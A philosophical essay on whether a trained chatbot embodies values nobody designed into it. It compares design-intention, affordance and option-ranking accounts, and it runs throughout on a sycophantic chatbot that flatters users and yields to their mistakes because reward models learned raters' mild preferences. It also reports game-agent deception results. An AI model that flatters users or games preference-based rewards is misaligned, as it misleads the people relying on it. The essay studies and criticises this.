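# Whether values no designer intended are embodied in a trained model

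## What it means for a machine to embody a value

Philosophers of technology ask whether a moral value, such as safety or fairness, can belong to an artifact itself and not only to the people who make or use it. They worked out their accounts on dikes, knives, benches and bridges, which designers plan in detail. A chatbot is a harder case because training can give it tendencies that nobody planned. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to give useful and honest answers, but after training it flatters users. It praises a weak business plan as brilliant and gives way when a user insists on a mistake. Nobody at the company asked for flattery or wrote code to produce it, and the company's written guidelines may even forbid it, yet the tendency is stable and appears with all sorts of users. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as "overly flattering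 or agreeable". One can say that such a chatbot embodies something bad, or that the flattery is a side effect of a product made for other ends. Choosing between these descriptions requires first working out what values are and how a model acquires its behaviour.

### Value and disvalue

To value something is to want it, prize it or care about it, and people can value worthless things. A value, as the term is used here, is something there is reason to care about, whether or not anyone does. Users of the flattering chatbot may enjoy the praise and come back for more, so they value it. But a user who is about to put her savings into the weak business plan has reason to want the truth, even if she enjoys the praise. A disvalue is something there is reason to oppose, such as deception or unfair exclusion.

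Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe the usual philosophical sense of "value" as what ought to be promoted in the world, such as autonomy, justice and well-being. They also cite a looser definition from design research, "what is important to people in their lives", which is closer to what people actually value. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, distinguishes a value from the act of endorsing it. When a person endorses fairness, the endorsement is that person's attitude, and fairness is what the attitude is about. Much of the argument over whether artifacts can have values depends on this distinction.

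The gap between valuing and value also matters in practice, because developers often train chatbots on records of what people prefer. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that strategies for giving AI systems good values tend to treat preferences as values in concrete form, which would mean that a machine that matches people's preferences also matches their values. Philosophers increasingly doubt this assumption, and flattery is about the simplest case in which it fails.

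### Intended, embodied and realized values

An intended value is one that the designers meant a system to serve. An embodied value belongs to the artifact itself. A realized value is one that the system's actual use brings about. The same three categories apply to disvalues.

An imaginary home blood-pressure monitor shows how intended, embodied and realized values can differ. Its makers want it to serve health and privacy. When people follow the leaflet, the monitor gives accurate readings that help them manage their condition, so on nearly any account it embodies the value of health, as its makers intended. But a flaw in the wireless link lets neighbours see the readings, so the monitor doesn't embody privacy, even though its makers intended it to. If an anxious man takes his blood pressure forty times a day and stops sleeping, his use of the monitor causes misery, a realized disvalue that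 nobody intended and that the monitor itself hardly seems to embody.

For an artifact to embody a value, the reason to praise or criticise it must come from the artifact and from what it does under normal circumstances. A complaint about an unusual pattern of use hardly seems to meet this condition. Philosophers call the general difficulty the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. Someone who promises to look after a neighbour's ugly vase has a reason to protect it, but the promise does not make the vase any better. Similarly, good intentions are a reason to think well of a product's makers, even if the product fails. A single crash is a reason to grieve, but it may be a freak event and therefore weak evidence that the car is unsafe. Buyers and regulators have a practical interest in embodied values too, since intentions do not guarantee results and realized values become known only once people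 are using the product.

Even if a value belongs to an artifact, it is not as fixed as the artifact's weight. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller imagines a gun floating in outer space, where nobody can use it and no standard applies to it, and then the same gun in the hands of aliens it cannot harm. The values it may have for humans do not hold for these aliens. An artifact's values are therefore relative to a setting. Miller says it remains open whether, within that setting, the value lies in the artifact or only in what people do with it.

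Philosophers disagree about what else embodiment requires. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that designers must have made the artifact for the sake of the value. By that condition, the flattering chatbot would not embody any value its designers didn't intend.

### The neutrality thesis

Some philosophers think that nothing falls into the middle category. They hold the neutrality thesis, which says that values belong to people and never to artifacts. Its best-known defender is Joseph Pitt, who in *Ethical Colonialism* accepts that artifacts have moral significance but traces all of it to how people view and use them. In a later paper, as Miller reconstructs it, Pitt argues that values in artifacts would have to be empirically identifiable, and that they are not. When he looks at roads and bridges, he finds bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much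 they weigh. The standard answer is that an artifact has a function as well as physical properties. Heyndels points out that an engineer who calls a hammer bad applies a standard that isn't in any description of its mass and shape. Historians and sociologists identify functions by ordinary research, and where a function is open to moral approval or condemnation, they can identify a value along with it.

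That answer seems good enough against the claim that artifacts can never embody values, though it does not show that any particular artifact does. Pitt's argument also depends on defining a value as an endorsement, which makes his conclusion too easy to reach, since nobody supposed that a bridge has attitudes. But some replies to him prove less than they appear to. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that no technology of scale is neutral, in the sense that each one changes the balance of possible outcomes. This is true, but floods also change that balance, so doing so is not enough to embody a value.

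The flattering chatbot poses some difficulty for Pitt's view, because a user who asks for harsh criticism and receives praise is not using a neutral tool to get flattery. Pitt would presumably direct the inquiry to the people who made the decisions, since he holds that we should focus on them rather than on the objects. With a trained model, we should examine which decisions those were.

### How training works

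A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. The weights start out random, and nobody sets them by hand.

Training begins with data, mostly text that people have written. A program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually comes next, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

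new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Many repetitions of this training step produce a base model, which continues text in the manner of its data, whatever that manner is. Gabriel and Ghazavi contrast machine learning with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov using an intricate set of hand-crafted rules. A programmer could in principle look for the rule behind a flaw in Deep Blue's play, but a trained model has no such set of rules to search.

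Developers then fine-tune the base model, training it further on material chosen to make it behave as a product should. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the company's procedure. The developers first train the base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, and the developers rate them using reward signals and update the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Unlike a loss, a reward is a number that training pushes up.

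People cannot rate every response that the model produces in training, so developers commonly train a second model, a reward model, to predict their ratings. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts it until the scores fit the raters' choices. A common formula is:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

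Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time.

Suppose raters pick the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering answer about 0.2 points higher. A chatbot that always produced the highest-scoring answer would then flatter every time, even though the raters only slightly preferred flattery. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. The raters in this example only chose between pairs of answers, and none of them voted for a chatbot that flatters.

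### What people choose, and who they are

People choose the training data, the loss, the size of the steps, the instructions to raters and the tests that a model must pass before release. Some of these choices already involve values. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, argues that even the design of learning algorithms, where the main aim is to draw good conclusions from data, inevitably involves judgments that rest on other values. This does not show that the finished model embodies those values, because a value can guide a choice that turns out badly.

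People do not choose a model's individual weights, or most of the tendencies those weights produce. OpenAI states that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour at the end of training, and that each signal "has its quirks". Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that training a model to express one value can change its behaviour on another, and that training in certain values can make it more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote of "unintended side effects" of desirable qualities such as being supportive, but philosophers dispute whether such tendencies are merely side effects.

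It is also unclear who "the designer" of a chatbot is. One group writes the guidelines, another writes model answers, and raters who may never meet either group compare responses. OpenAI describes testing many minor adjustments independently before combining them in one updated model, and its reward signals have included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. Some of the ideal responses come from earlier models rather than people. The guideline writers may oppose flattery while a product team asks for more warmth and users reward praise. Anyone who ties embodiment to the designer's intention therefore has to explain whose intention counts and what happens when intentions conflict.

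### Disposition, embodiment and blame

Disputes about cases like this one often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether the chatbot has a disposition to flatter is an empirical question. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, so a single fawning reply is poor evidence of one. Gabriel and Ghazavi make this point about compassion and care. They treat both as standing dispositions, so saying that a system has one is a claim about what it would do across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. A tester could submit the same mediocre poem many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and check whether the chatbot praises it more when the user claims to have written it. If it does so across topics and wordings, it has a disposition to flatter.

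Such a test cannot settle whether the chatbot embodies a disvalue. Two philosophers could accept every result and still disagree, because one thinks embodiment requires that somebody meant the chatbot to flatter and the other does not. They disagree about what embodiment is, so they have to argue about which definition is useful and leads to sensible conclusions across a range of cases.

Blame depends on what particular people knew, what they could have found out and what they did about it. Heyndels argues that people can be responsible even without a clear intention, since ignorance can itself be culpable, especially in those who make new technologies for large numbers of people. So a company that skipped an obvious test might be to blame for its chatbot's flattery, even if the chatbot does not embody that disvalue on a strict definition. If a model embodies a disvalue that nobody could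 have detected at the time, there may be no one to blame. Calling the model value-laden does not shift responsibility onto it, and Heyndels insists that human beings remain the proper targets of blame.

A model also does not have to be a moral agent to embody a value. Brey (2014) describes agents as beings capable of intentional actions that depend on rational thought, and moral agents as those whom people expect to exercise moral judgment and hold accountable when they act immorally. Young children, animals and inanimate objects do not qualify as moral agents. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have argued that some AI systems do, because they interact with their surroundings, change state on their own and adapt. We can ask what a chatbot embodies without settling that dispute. Heyndels's examples of value-laden artifacts include city benches with spikes that keep homeless people from sleeping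 on them. Such a bench embodies the disvalue of unfair exclusion if any artifact does, even though nobody holds the bench responsible.

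## The definition that requires a designer's intention

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, both at Delft University of Technology, wanted to show that engineers can build moral values into their products, which the neutrality thesis denies. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, proposed that an artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value "due to the fact that" its makers designed it for the value. In 2020 van de Poel extended the definition to AI systems. In short form it reads:

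An artifact embodies value V if it is conducive to V because its designers designed it for V.

An artifact is conducive to a value if proper use of it helps to bring the value about. The definition requires that the designers aimed at the value (the design-intention condition) and that the artifact is conducive to it. The word "because" in the definition means that the aim must also help explain the effect. To design for a value, designers must at least try to give the artifact the capacity to serve it, and they may also block uses that would destroy the value.

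A sea dike embodies safety, since engineers design it to protect people from floods and it protects them because it was designed to. A bread knife can kill, but its makers designed it to cut bread. Killing has no place in its use plan, which is the designer's account of how to use an artifact to reach its goal. The knife therefore fails the design-intention condition and does not embody the disvalue of killing. The makers of a faulty pacemaker aimed at human well-being, but the device does not embody well-being because it doesn't help its patients.

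None of these cases tests the link between the designers' intention and the result. Suppose a heater's makers add an alarm to make it safe, but the alarm never works. The cheap thermostat happens to cut out before anything can catch fire. The makers designed the heater to be safe, and it is, but only by luck, so under this definition it does not embody safety. Similarly, a company could aim for an honest chatbot and get one, but it may be unable to tell whether its own efforts or the training text in general made the model honest.

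An artifact can embody a value that isn't part of its function. A chemical plant's function is to make chemicals, but it can also embody safety if engineers designed it to make accidents unlikely. A museum may use a hygrometer to protect its paintings, but the hygrometer doesn't embody the protection of art, because its makers designed it to measure humidity. So a chatbot whose function is to answer questions could also embody honesty or privacy, if somebody worked to build those values in.

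### Why bring in the designer's intention?

Van de Poel considers intended and realized values insufficient because the reasons they give may not come from the artifact itself, which is the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. He also wants people to be able to check AI systems against the lists of values that public bodies and engineering associations have published for them.

Other researchers have adopted these distinctions. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI ethics, finds a significant gap between the intended, embodied and realized values of AI systems. In one of its examples, developers may add explanations of an AI system's output so that people can trust the system with good reason, but the explanations can also foster unjustified trust.

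The definition looks for reasons in the artifact but also requires the designer's intention, which may seem odd. Kroes and Verbeek describe one way to connect the two in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, the collection in which the 2014 chapter appeared. A technical artifact is a material thing that people make for practical ends. If those ends help to make it the artifact it is, the values behind them are at least partly in it.

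On this view, an artifact's value is relational but can still be a value for its own sake. Kroes and van de Poel compare it to the value of a mother's wedding ring, which depends on whose ring it was as well as on the gold. They also allow an artifact to embody a value that it doesn't achieve in every setting. A speed bump embodies traffic safety because its designers made it to slow cars down. If someone puts one on a racing track to test the drivers' skill, it may not make anyone safer, but its design still gives it the potential to do so on ordinary streets.

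This argument shows that a designer's intention can contribute to an artifact's value, but not that an artifact can embody a value only if a designer intended it. The 2014 paper claimed only that its conditions were sufficient, and added that "whether they are necessary conditions remains to be seen". Sufficient conditions were enough, because a single dike that embodies safety refutes the thesis that no artifact embodies any value. The paper mentioned that cars pollute as a result of their design, though nobody intends the pollution, and set such features aside. When van de Poel turned to AI, he treated both conditions as necessary. The conclusion that a chatbot doesn't embody its unplanned flattery depends on this later, stronger claim.

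His main support for the stronger claim is the example of a bread knife. He argues that if we drop the requirement of intention, we would have to say that the knife embodies killing, and artifacts would embody far too many values. But the knife kills only when somebody departs from its use plan, so a rule that counted only the effects of proper use would exclude killing, whatever the makers intended.

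### The recommender and the duty to redesign

The most difficult case for van de Poel's definition is his own example of a recommender system, which chooses videos or articles for each user. Its designers want it to serve customers, but suppose it systematically feeds echo chambers, in which people mostly see opinions they already hold, and so contributes to untruth and disrespect. The designers never intended this, so the definition implies that the system embodies neither disvalue. Van de Poel concedes that this might seem mistaken.

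It does seem mistaken, and the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem does not help here. The customers use the recommender as its designers planned, and the effect is regular. Our reasons to object come from how the system works, as they should if a value or disvalue belongs to the artifact.

Van de Poel replies that design continues after release. He borrows a distinction from Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes, who developed the theory of use plans. Some people use an artifact as its designers planned, and others depart from the plan for their own purposes. A few work out a new plan and pass it on to others, which van de Poel counts as redesign even if the object stays physically the same. If nurses discover that a baby monitor lets them hear patients at night, and write instructions for other wards, they have redesigned the monitor. A good effect that nobody planned can become intended in this way,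 and the artifact embodies it from then on.

People seldom adopt a harmful effect as a goal. Van de Poel argues that when a disvalue keeps appearing, the designers (and users) eventually become obliged to redesign the artifact. It is then no longer enough that they don't intend the harm, and they must aim at the opposite value. In the meantime, he suggests, we may say that the recommender fails to embody certain positive values rather than that it embodies disvalues.

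This has some merit, because it puts pressure on the people who can change the system and preserves a real difference between a recommender that spreads falsehoods by accident and one that a propaganda ministry commissioned for the purpose. But after training, a chatbot might be patient with confused users and also flatter them, though nobody planned either tendency. The company is pleased with the patience, advertises it and takes care to preserve it in the next round of training, so by this definition the chatbot comes to embody patience. The company regrets the flattery but does nothing about it, so the chatbot embodies no disvalue. The two tendencies may be equally stable and may have arisen in the same way, so the definition separates them by the company's attitude. Yet it was supposed to keep the assessment of the product separate from, among other things, approval of good intentions.

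A defender could correctly answer that the rule treats both tendencies alike, since neither embodies a value unless a designer intended it. But people readily claim the good they have done by accident and rarely claim the harm. Anyone who applies a definition with this rule to a technology whose makers mean well will therefore still tend to find embodied goods and missing goods, and hardly ever an embodied evil.

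The line is harder to draw if a company learns that its chatbot's flattery keeps people subscribed and decides to leave the chatbot alone. The company has made no effort to produce flattery, so perhaps it has not designed for it. If it then rejects an update because the update would make the chatbot blunter, it has made an effort to keep the flattery. The disvalue is presumably now embodied, even though the decision left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

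Saying that the recommender "fails to embody truth" is not equivalent to saying that it "embodies untruth", although its designers have to change the system either way. A toaster also fails to embody truth, but that is not a fault in a toaster. The recommender is faulty because it leads people away from the truth, and the first description leaves this out. Van de Poel could add that the recommender's designers have a duty to make it truthful, while the toaster's designers have no such duty. But then the complaint is that people have neglected an obligation, and the reason for it no longer comes from the artifact. The obligation also begins only once the harm has become systematic, though the recommender may have worked the same way from its first day.

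### Values that a model learns

In van de Poel's account, an AI system includes people, institutions and ordinary equipment, along with artificial agents and the coded rules that regulate them. An artificial agent is a computer system or robot that interacts with its surroundings and can adapt its own behaviour. It can embody values because people design it, but it can't embed values in anything else because it has no intentions. Developers sometimes train a chatbot on answers that an earlier model wrote. On this view, only the developers who chose those answers could embed values in the chatbot, not the earlier model.

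How an agent gets its values then makes a large difference. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) contrasts values written into explicit rules with values learned from datasets or interactions. For example, a programmer can write a rule that doctors must not share a patient's records without the patient's consent, which reflects the value of privacy. Van de Poel draws a similar line between agents designed "top-down", from an ethical theory or a set of values, and agents designed "bottom-up", which acquire values from their environment. Top-down agents typically embody some values, while bottom-up agents embody none at first and risk learning disvalues along with values.

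He says this about machines that can represent moral categories and reason about them. People may dispute whether a chatbot can, but his reason still applies because it concerns where the values came from. A base model, trained only to continue text, would embody no moral values at first, however courteous or prejudiced its output, unless its developers chose the text with such values in mind. Fine-tuning mixes the two routes. If developers write honest example answers and reward honest replies, and this makes the model honest, it embodies honesty. If the same rewards also make it flatter people, it does not embody flattery, even though nothing in the weights distinguishes the two tendencies.

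Gabriel and Ghazavi would probably classify these cases differently. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reports their view that AI systems embody values through the objectives developers optimize them for and the behaviours the systems learn as a result. Van de Poel could accept the claim about objectives if the developers chose them for the sake of a value. The claim about learned behaviours seems to count the flattery as well.

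Van de Poel also applies a looser standard of design to social customs. He holds that the norm of greeting one's neighbours embodies politeness because people create such norms, implicitly or explicitly, to serve politeness. If implicit design is enough for a custom that grew out of many people's habits, perhaps it is also enough for a model tendency that grew out of many raters' choices. He could reply that people who keep up the custom care about politeness, while a rater who prefers the more pleasant of two answers isn't trying to produce a model that flatters. That reply seems fair, but it makes the result depend on the raters' motives, and some raters may have wanted to be flattered.

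He loosens the definition for whole systems too, because they mostly grow out of earlier ones and nobody designs them from start to finish. A system embodies a value if components that people designed for that value make the system conducive to it. A chatbot service could embody privacy because of a separate filter that blocks personal data, even if the model itself would leak the data. This makes it easier for a system to embody values that somebody wanted in at least one part of it, but the definition still excludes flattery that nobody wanted in any part.

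Learning can also remove a value. Van de Poel says that an artificial agent "disembodies" a value if it adapts itself so that it is no longer conducive to that value under normal circumstances. Suppose that a chatbot is honest after one round of fine-tuning, but a second round, intended to make it warmer, leads it to praise bad work. It no longer embodies honesty, although the term "disembodies" fits imperfectly because the company retrained the chatbot. The definition requires both an intention and an effect, so a value disappears when its effect does, even if nobody intended the loss. For the same reason, the chatbot cannot gain a disvalue unless somebody intends the gain. The definition therefore describes the loss of honesty correctly, but it has no equally direct description of the chatbot's new habit of telling people what they want to hear.

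### Meta-values

Van de Poel later put more weight on controlling such changes than on classifying them. His *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023) distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences: developers took too little care, they lacked knowledge that reasonable care would not have given them, or the outcome was still open because it depended on events and choices that had not happened yet. He thinks the last two are especially likely with AI systems, since the properties of these systems depend on how they evolve as well as on their original design.

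Designing a system for fairness or autonomy is a way of taking care, so he considers it necessary but not sufficient. He is more sceptical of giving machines their own moral reasoning, because we don't fully understand human moral capacities, and complicated systems built to control their surroundings tend to produce more surprises.

He proposes that designers also build in "meta-values", which govern how a system may change. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. A system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore one, and people should be able to find out how and why it changed. Designers should make these features immutable, so that the system cannot lose them as it learns. He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may change. He does not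 expect meta-values to prevent every bad consequence. He regards the introduction of AI into society as an experiment and wants people to be able to correct its course.

OpenAI did something of this sort in 2025, when it replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT with an earlier one. For a trained model, the immutable part would probably have to lie outside the weights, in an archive of old versions and a record of changes, because further training can alter the tendencies that the weights produce. Such an archive satisfies van de Poel's definition, since engineers set it up to make changes reversible and it does so because of how they designed it.

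The meta-values do not settle the case of the recommender. But van de Poel allows that an AI system may acquire undesirable properties as it evolves, as well as lose the values it once embodied. If flattery is a stable and undesirable property of a chatbot, and it comes from the chatbot's own workings, the main remaining dispute is whether to call it embodied.

### Klenk's objections

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, raises several objections to the 2014 definition. He would look at what an artifact enables people to do instead of what its designer intended. He does not claim that his objections are conclusive, and some are stronger than others.

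One problem with this definition is that nobody can see a designer's intention, and the finished object is a poor guide to it. A designer may choose wood to save money, to buy locally, to make the object pleasant to touch or to avoid a health hazard, and the wood looks the same in each case. So if embodied values depend on intentions, Klenk argues, we will often be unable to tell which values an artifact embodies. Kroes and van de Poel offer a partial answer in their chapter. They suggest observing what value the artifact realizes in various settings when people use it properly, and inferring the embodied value from that. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't reveal what the designer intended. Documents can help with that, as Klenk acknowledges, and some AI companies publish long guidelines for their models' behaviour. We may then know quite well that a company wanted honesty. But the definition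 also requires that the model be honest because the company wanted it to be, and that remains unclear.

In his objection from replicas, a designer makes a prototype and records her intentions, and a manufacturer with quite different intentions copies it exactly. The copies are physically indistinguishable from the original, but on the 2014 definition they may embody different values. The best reply is that physical duplicates can differ in value, as in the wedding ring example. A daughter has reason to treasure her mother's ring but not a perfect copy of it.

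But safety probably doesn't depend on an object's history the way a keepsake's value does. If engineers build one embankment to hold back the sea and an identical one to carry a road, the two protect the people behind them equally well. Families choosing where to live would have no reason to prefer the one intended as a dike. Kroes and van de Poel themselves set aside values that come from an object's history alone, such as the interest of the guillotine that killed Louis XVI, because such values don't depend on technical features. The reply therefore shows that duplicates can differ in some values, but it is doubtful that they can differ in the values that matter most in engineering.

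The case is realistic for trained models, since anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly. Suppose one company releases a model that unintentionally flatters users, and a second company copies it for a companionship app because it flatters. If selecting the model and writing a new use plan count as redesign, then under this definition only the second company's copy embodies the disvalue, even though a lonely user would receive the same replies from either model. The difference in intention is a good reason to judge the companies differently, but a weak reason to say that only one of the models is flawed.

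Klenk also objects that the definition fixes an artifact's values at its creation. The past cannot change, so an artifact could lose a value by ceasing to work but could never acquire a new one. Yet people give old technologies new purposes, as when they used portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons. Van de Poel has a good answer, because his later account of redesign lets users give an artifact a new plan and with it new values. But on that account, a new value still requires somebody's intention. If a million people gradually come to rely on a chatbot for comfort, and nobody adopts this as a purpose or recommends it to others, the chatbot's embodied values do not change.

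The remaining objection is that designers may disagree, which leaves it unclear whose intention counts. Van de Poel's "because" suggests a partial answer, which is that the relevant intentions are those that explain why the artifact has the effect. If the people who wrote a chatbot's guidelines oppose flattery, but the flattery comes from a reward that the product team introduced, then the product team's intention is the relevant one. The product team wanted warmth, though, and whether they designed for flattery depends on how specifically we describe their aim. Asking for a chatbot that makes users feel good about their work is rather close to asking for one that flatters them.

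## Definitions that drop the designer's intention

Klenk's alternative definition looks at what an artifact lets people do. In slightly simplified form it reads:

An artifact embodies a value if and only if it gives some people, under certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to respond to positively. If there is reason to respond to the ability negatively, the artifact embodies a disvalue.

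An object affords an action if it makes that action possible or easier for certain users in certain circumstances. An assault rifle affords easy killing to nearly anyone who picks it up, and there is reason to oppose that, so the rifle embodies a disvalue whatever its designer intended. Both of the identical embankments embody safety, whatever their builders wanted. An artifact can also gain or lose values as people learn new skills or circumstances change. Klenk ends by allowing that intentions might also give an artifact values, although the "if and only if" in his definition seems to rule out a value that comes from intentions alone.

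Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, cites both accounts to explain why values that engineers build into a product are likely to be realized when people use it. The accounts agree about a dike, so he can draw on either. They disagree about values and disvalues that nobody built in.

### Klenk's argument

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so a ledge may be a seat for one and not for the other. Klenk builds the following argument on this idea:

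1. Artifacts have affordances.
2. Affordances are response-dependent properties.
3. So artifacts have response-dependent properties.
4. Response-dependent properties are values.
5. So artifacts embody values.

Few people would deny that artifacts have affordances. Klenk argues that a chair affords sitting even if the affordance comes only from its physical shape and not from its function as an artifact, because the shape and the function both belong to the chair.

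A response-dependent property depends partly on the object and partly on its context, including what people are able to do. Klenk's claim is about how people could respond, whether or not anyone does, so it does not support the neutrality thesis by making users the source of the values. A tomato in a closed fridge is still red because it would look red to people with normal sight in normal light. Similarly, hunting tools in Greenland afforded hunting even when stranded Europeans, who had never learned the techniques, could not use them. Affordances are objective in the sense that people can investigate whether an object has one and get the answer wrong.

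The claim that response-dependent properties are values cannot be literally true. Being light enough to lift is a response-dependent property, but it is hardly a value. Klenk explains the claim as meaning that such properties can be valuable, much as a person's disposition to tell the truth can be valuable even while nobody is asking her anything. This is more plausible, but even if artifacts have response-dependent properties and some response-dependent properties are valuable, it does not follow that any artifact has a valuable one. The examples have to show that some artifacts do, and I think most readers would accept them. A rifle makes killing easy, an armchair makes rest easy, and there is reason to care about both.

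One could still argue that the value lies in the killing or resting that an object enables, not in the object itself. Klenk replies that enabling an action can itself be good or bad. For example, people have reason to object to a loaded gun in a nursery before any child has touched it.

### Too many values

Van de Poel's worry about the bread knife, that artifacts would embody too many values if intentions didn't matter, applies to this definition. Someone can smother a person with a pillow or start a fire with a hymn book. Klenk cannot exclude such cases as improper use in van de Poel's sense, because that depends on the designer's plan, so he needs a different limit.

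Klenk grades an affordance by how many people would have the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried in normal circumstances, and how normal those circumstances are. By these standards, a rifle affords killing to a high degree and a spoon hardly at all. His example is a 2008 comic film about a man who murders someone with a spoon, which takes him years. The spoon does afford killing, but it would be absurd to treat it like a rifle.

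This rules out the spoon, but van de Poel's example was a knife. Nearly every adult could use a bread knife to kill someone in an ordinary kitchen, with a fair chance of succeeding. The knife is ruled out only if wanting to kill somebody counts as an abnormal circumstance, but that would also rule out a rifle in a peaceful town and a nuclear missile, which nobody expects to launch in normal circumstances. Klenk could instead accept that the bread knife embodies a little of the disvalue of killing, far outweighed by its usefulness. This isn't absurd, since airport security staff take bread knives from passengers but let them keep their spoons.

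The missile example also shows that the grade must reflect how bad the outcome would be, as well as how common it is. Klenk treats the strength of our reasons separately from the grade, so somebody has to combine the two. He also concedes that nobody is likely to define normality or relevance without value judgments, but he hopes that a tacit understanding tied to people's practical interests will be enough.

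In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) accepts most of Klenk's account but thinks it needs more psychology. He draws on Roy Dings and proposes grading affordances by their meaningfulness and force. An affordance is meaningful if it connects with a person's history, values or plans. One person may see a forest path as a way out, while another sees it as the way home. Affordances also become more meaningful as people see why they might do something, as well as how. A person can see how to grip a handle, but someone who cares about waste may also see a reason to recycle an old cardboard box.

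Force is how strongly an object invites or demands an action. Designers can increase it by exploiting predictable habits of mind. Tollon reports that when British pension schemes began to enrol workers unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%. The workers could have saved before, but the new default made them much more likely to do so.

This idea suits software well. A chatbot that praises every draft unprompted promotes flattery more strongly than one that flatters only when a user seeks compliments. But Tollon's main example is less convincing. He ranks an AK-47 above a handgun because its designers wanted it to be as lethal as possible, whereas a small handgun is arguably only for self-defence. That ranking again depends on the designer's intention. He could compare their rates of fire instead, but rate of fire measures how well a weapon kills,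 not how tempting it is to fire, and a pistol in a bedside drawer may be more tempting to fire than an AK-47.

Meaningfulness raises a different problem, because the more a grade depends on one person's history, the less it describes the artifact. Tollon answers that a glass of water affords drinking whether or not anybody is thirsty, and that thirst changes only how strongly the water attracts a person. This keeps the affordance objective, but an evaluator grading the attraction must still decide whose thirst to count. Typical users are a reasonable choice for water, but for a chatbot, lonely and anxious users may deserve more weight than their share of the user base.

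Grading therefore produces a scale without a cut-off, which is enough for many purposes. A buyer can compare two chatbots without deciding how much flattery it takes to embody a disvalue, and van de Poel's long list of unwanted values becomes harmless if most of them are close to zero. But a regulator who must approve or ban a product needs a cut-off and has to find the reasons for it elsewhere, such as in the consequences of a wrong decision. The scale also leaves no separate category for side effects, since even a weak or trivial affordance is embodied to a small degree.

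### When the artifact acts

Unlike a knife, which does nothing until somebody uses it, a chatbot writes its own sentences, and they may not be the ones the user wanted. Klenk's definition is in terms of abilities, and he explains that an affordance makes an outcome more likely provided that the person aims at it. A user who asks for blunt criticism of her business plan is not aiming to be flattered. If the chatbot flatters her anyway, the complaint must strictly be that it does not afford her honest advice. This has the same defect as saying that the recommender fails to embody truth, because it is also true of a toaster.

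One solution is to look for somebody else who gains an ability. A spiked bench lets a city keep homeless people away, and a flattering chatbot may let a company keep its customers with empty praise. But on this view, the chatbot would embody no disvalue if the flattery brought the company nothing, even though it misled the same people.

It seems better to widen the notion of an ability to include things that happen to people as well as things they do, as Klenk does in one passage. Gibson counted falling off among a cliff's affordances, though walkers don't aim to fall. Similarly, being misled is an affordance of a flattering chatbot for people who rely on it in ordinary use. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) applies the concept in a similarly broad way, using affordances to help explain what people notice and how they are disposed to respond, as well as what they can do. None of this requires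 a technology to have intentions or moral beliefs.

The wider reading gives a sensible result for the chatbot. But if anything that regularly happens to users counts as an affordance, the account becomes hard to distinguish from the simpler view that an artifact embodies whatever its normal use tends to bring about. That view may well be right, but the concept of an affordance adds little to it.

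### Values as a ranking of options

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert start from the model's choices. They accept much of Pitt's idea that a value ranks states of affairs and motivates action. Pitt finds no values in a bridge because it ranks nothing, but some AI systems choose among options in pursuit of a goal. Swoboda and Lauwaert hold that such a system embodies moral values if it contains a computational model of morality that ranks the options according to those values, and if it reliably acts on that ranking. They compare the system to an honest customer who cannot afford a book and could easily steal it, but ranks putting it back on the shelf above slipping it into her bag.

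Swoboda and Lauwaert require more than reliable good behaviour for a system to embody a value. A cash machine shows customers their true balance, but they deny that it embodies honesty, because it only follows instructions and has no representation of any moral concept. Van de Poel could say that it does embody honesty, if its makers designed it to be honest and succeeded. So dropping the designer's intention does not necessarily make a definition broader.

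Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games in which Alexander Pan and colleagues labelled choices for killing, stealing, deception and other harms. Some agents learned only to collect the games' rewards. Others also had an "artificial conscience", a language model fine-tuned on everyday moral judgments that scored how immoral each option was. A high score lowered the agent's expected reward for choosing that option. Agents with the conscience behaved better than those without it on ten of thirteen measures, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. When a prompt told agents built on a language model to behave morally, they improved on every measure except deception, on which they became marginally worse.

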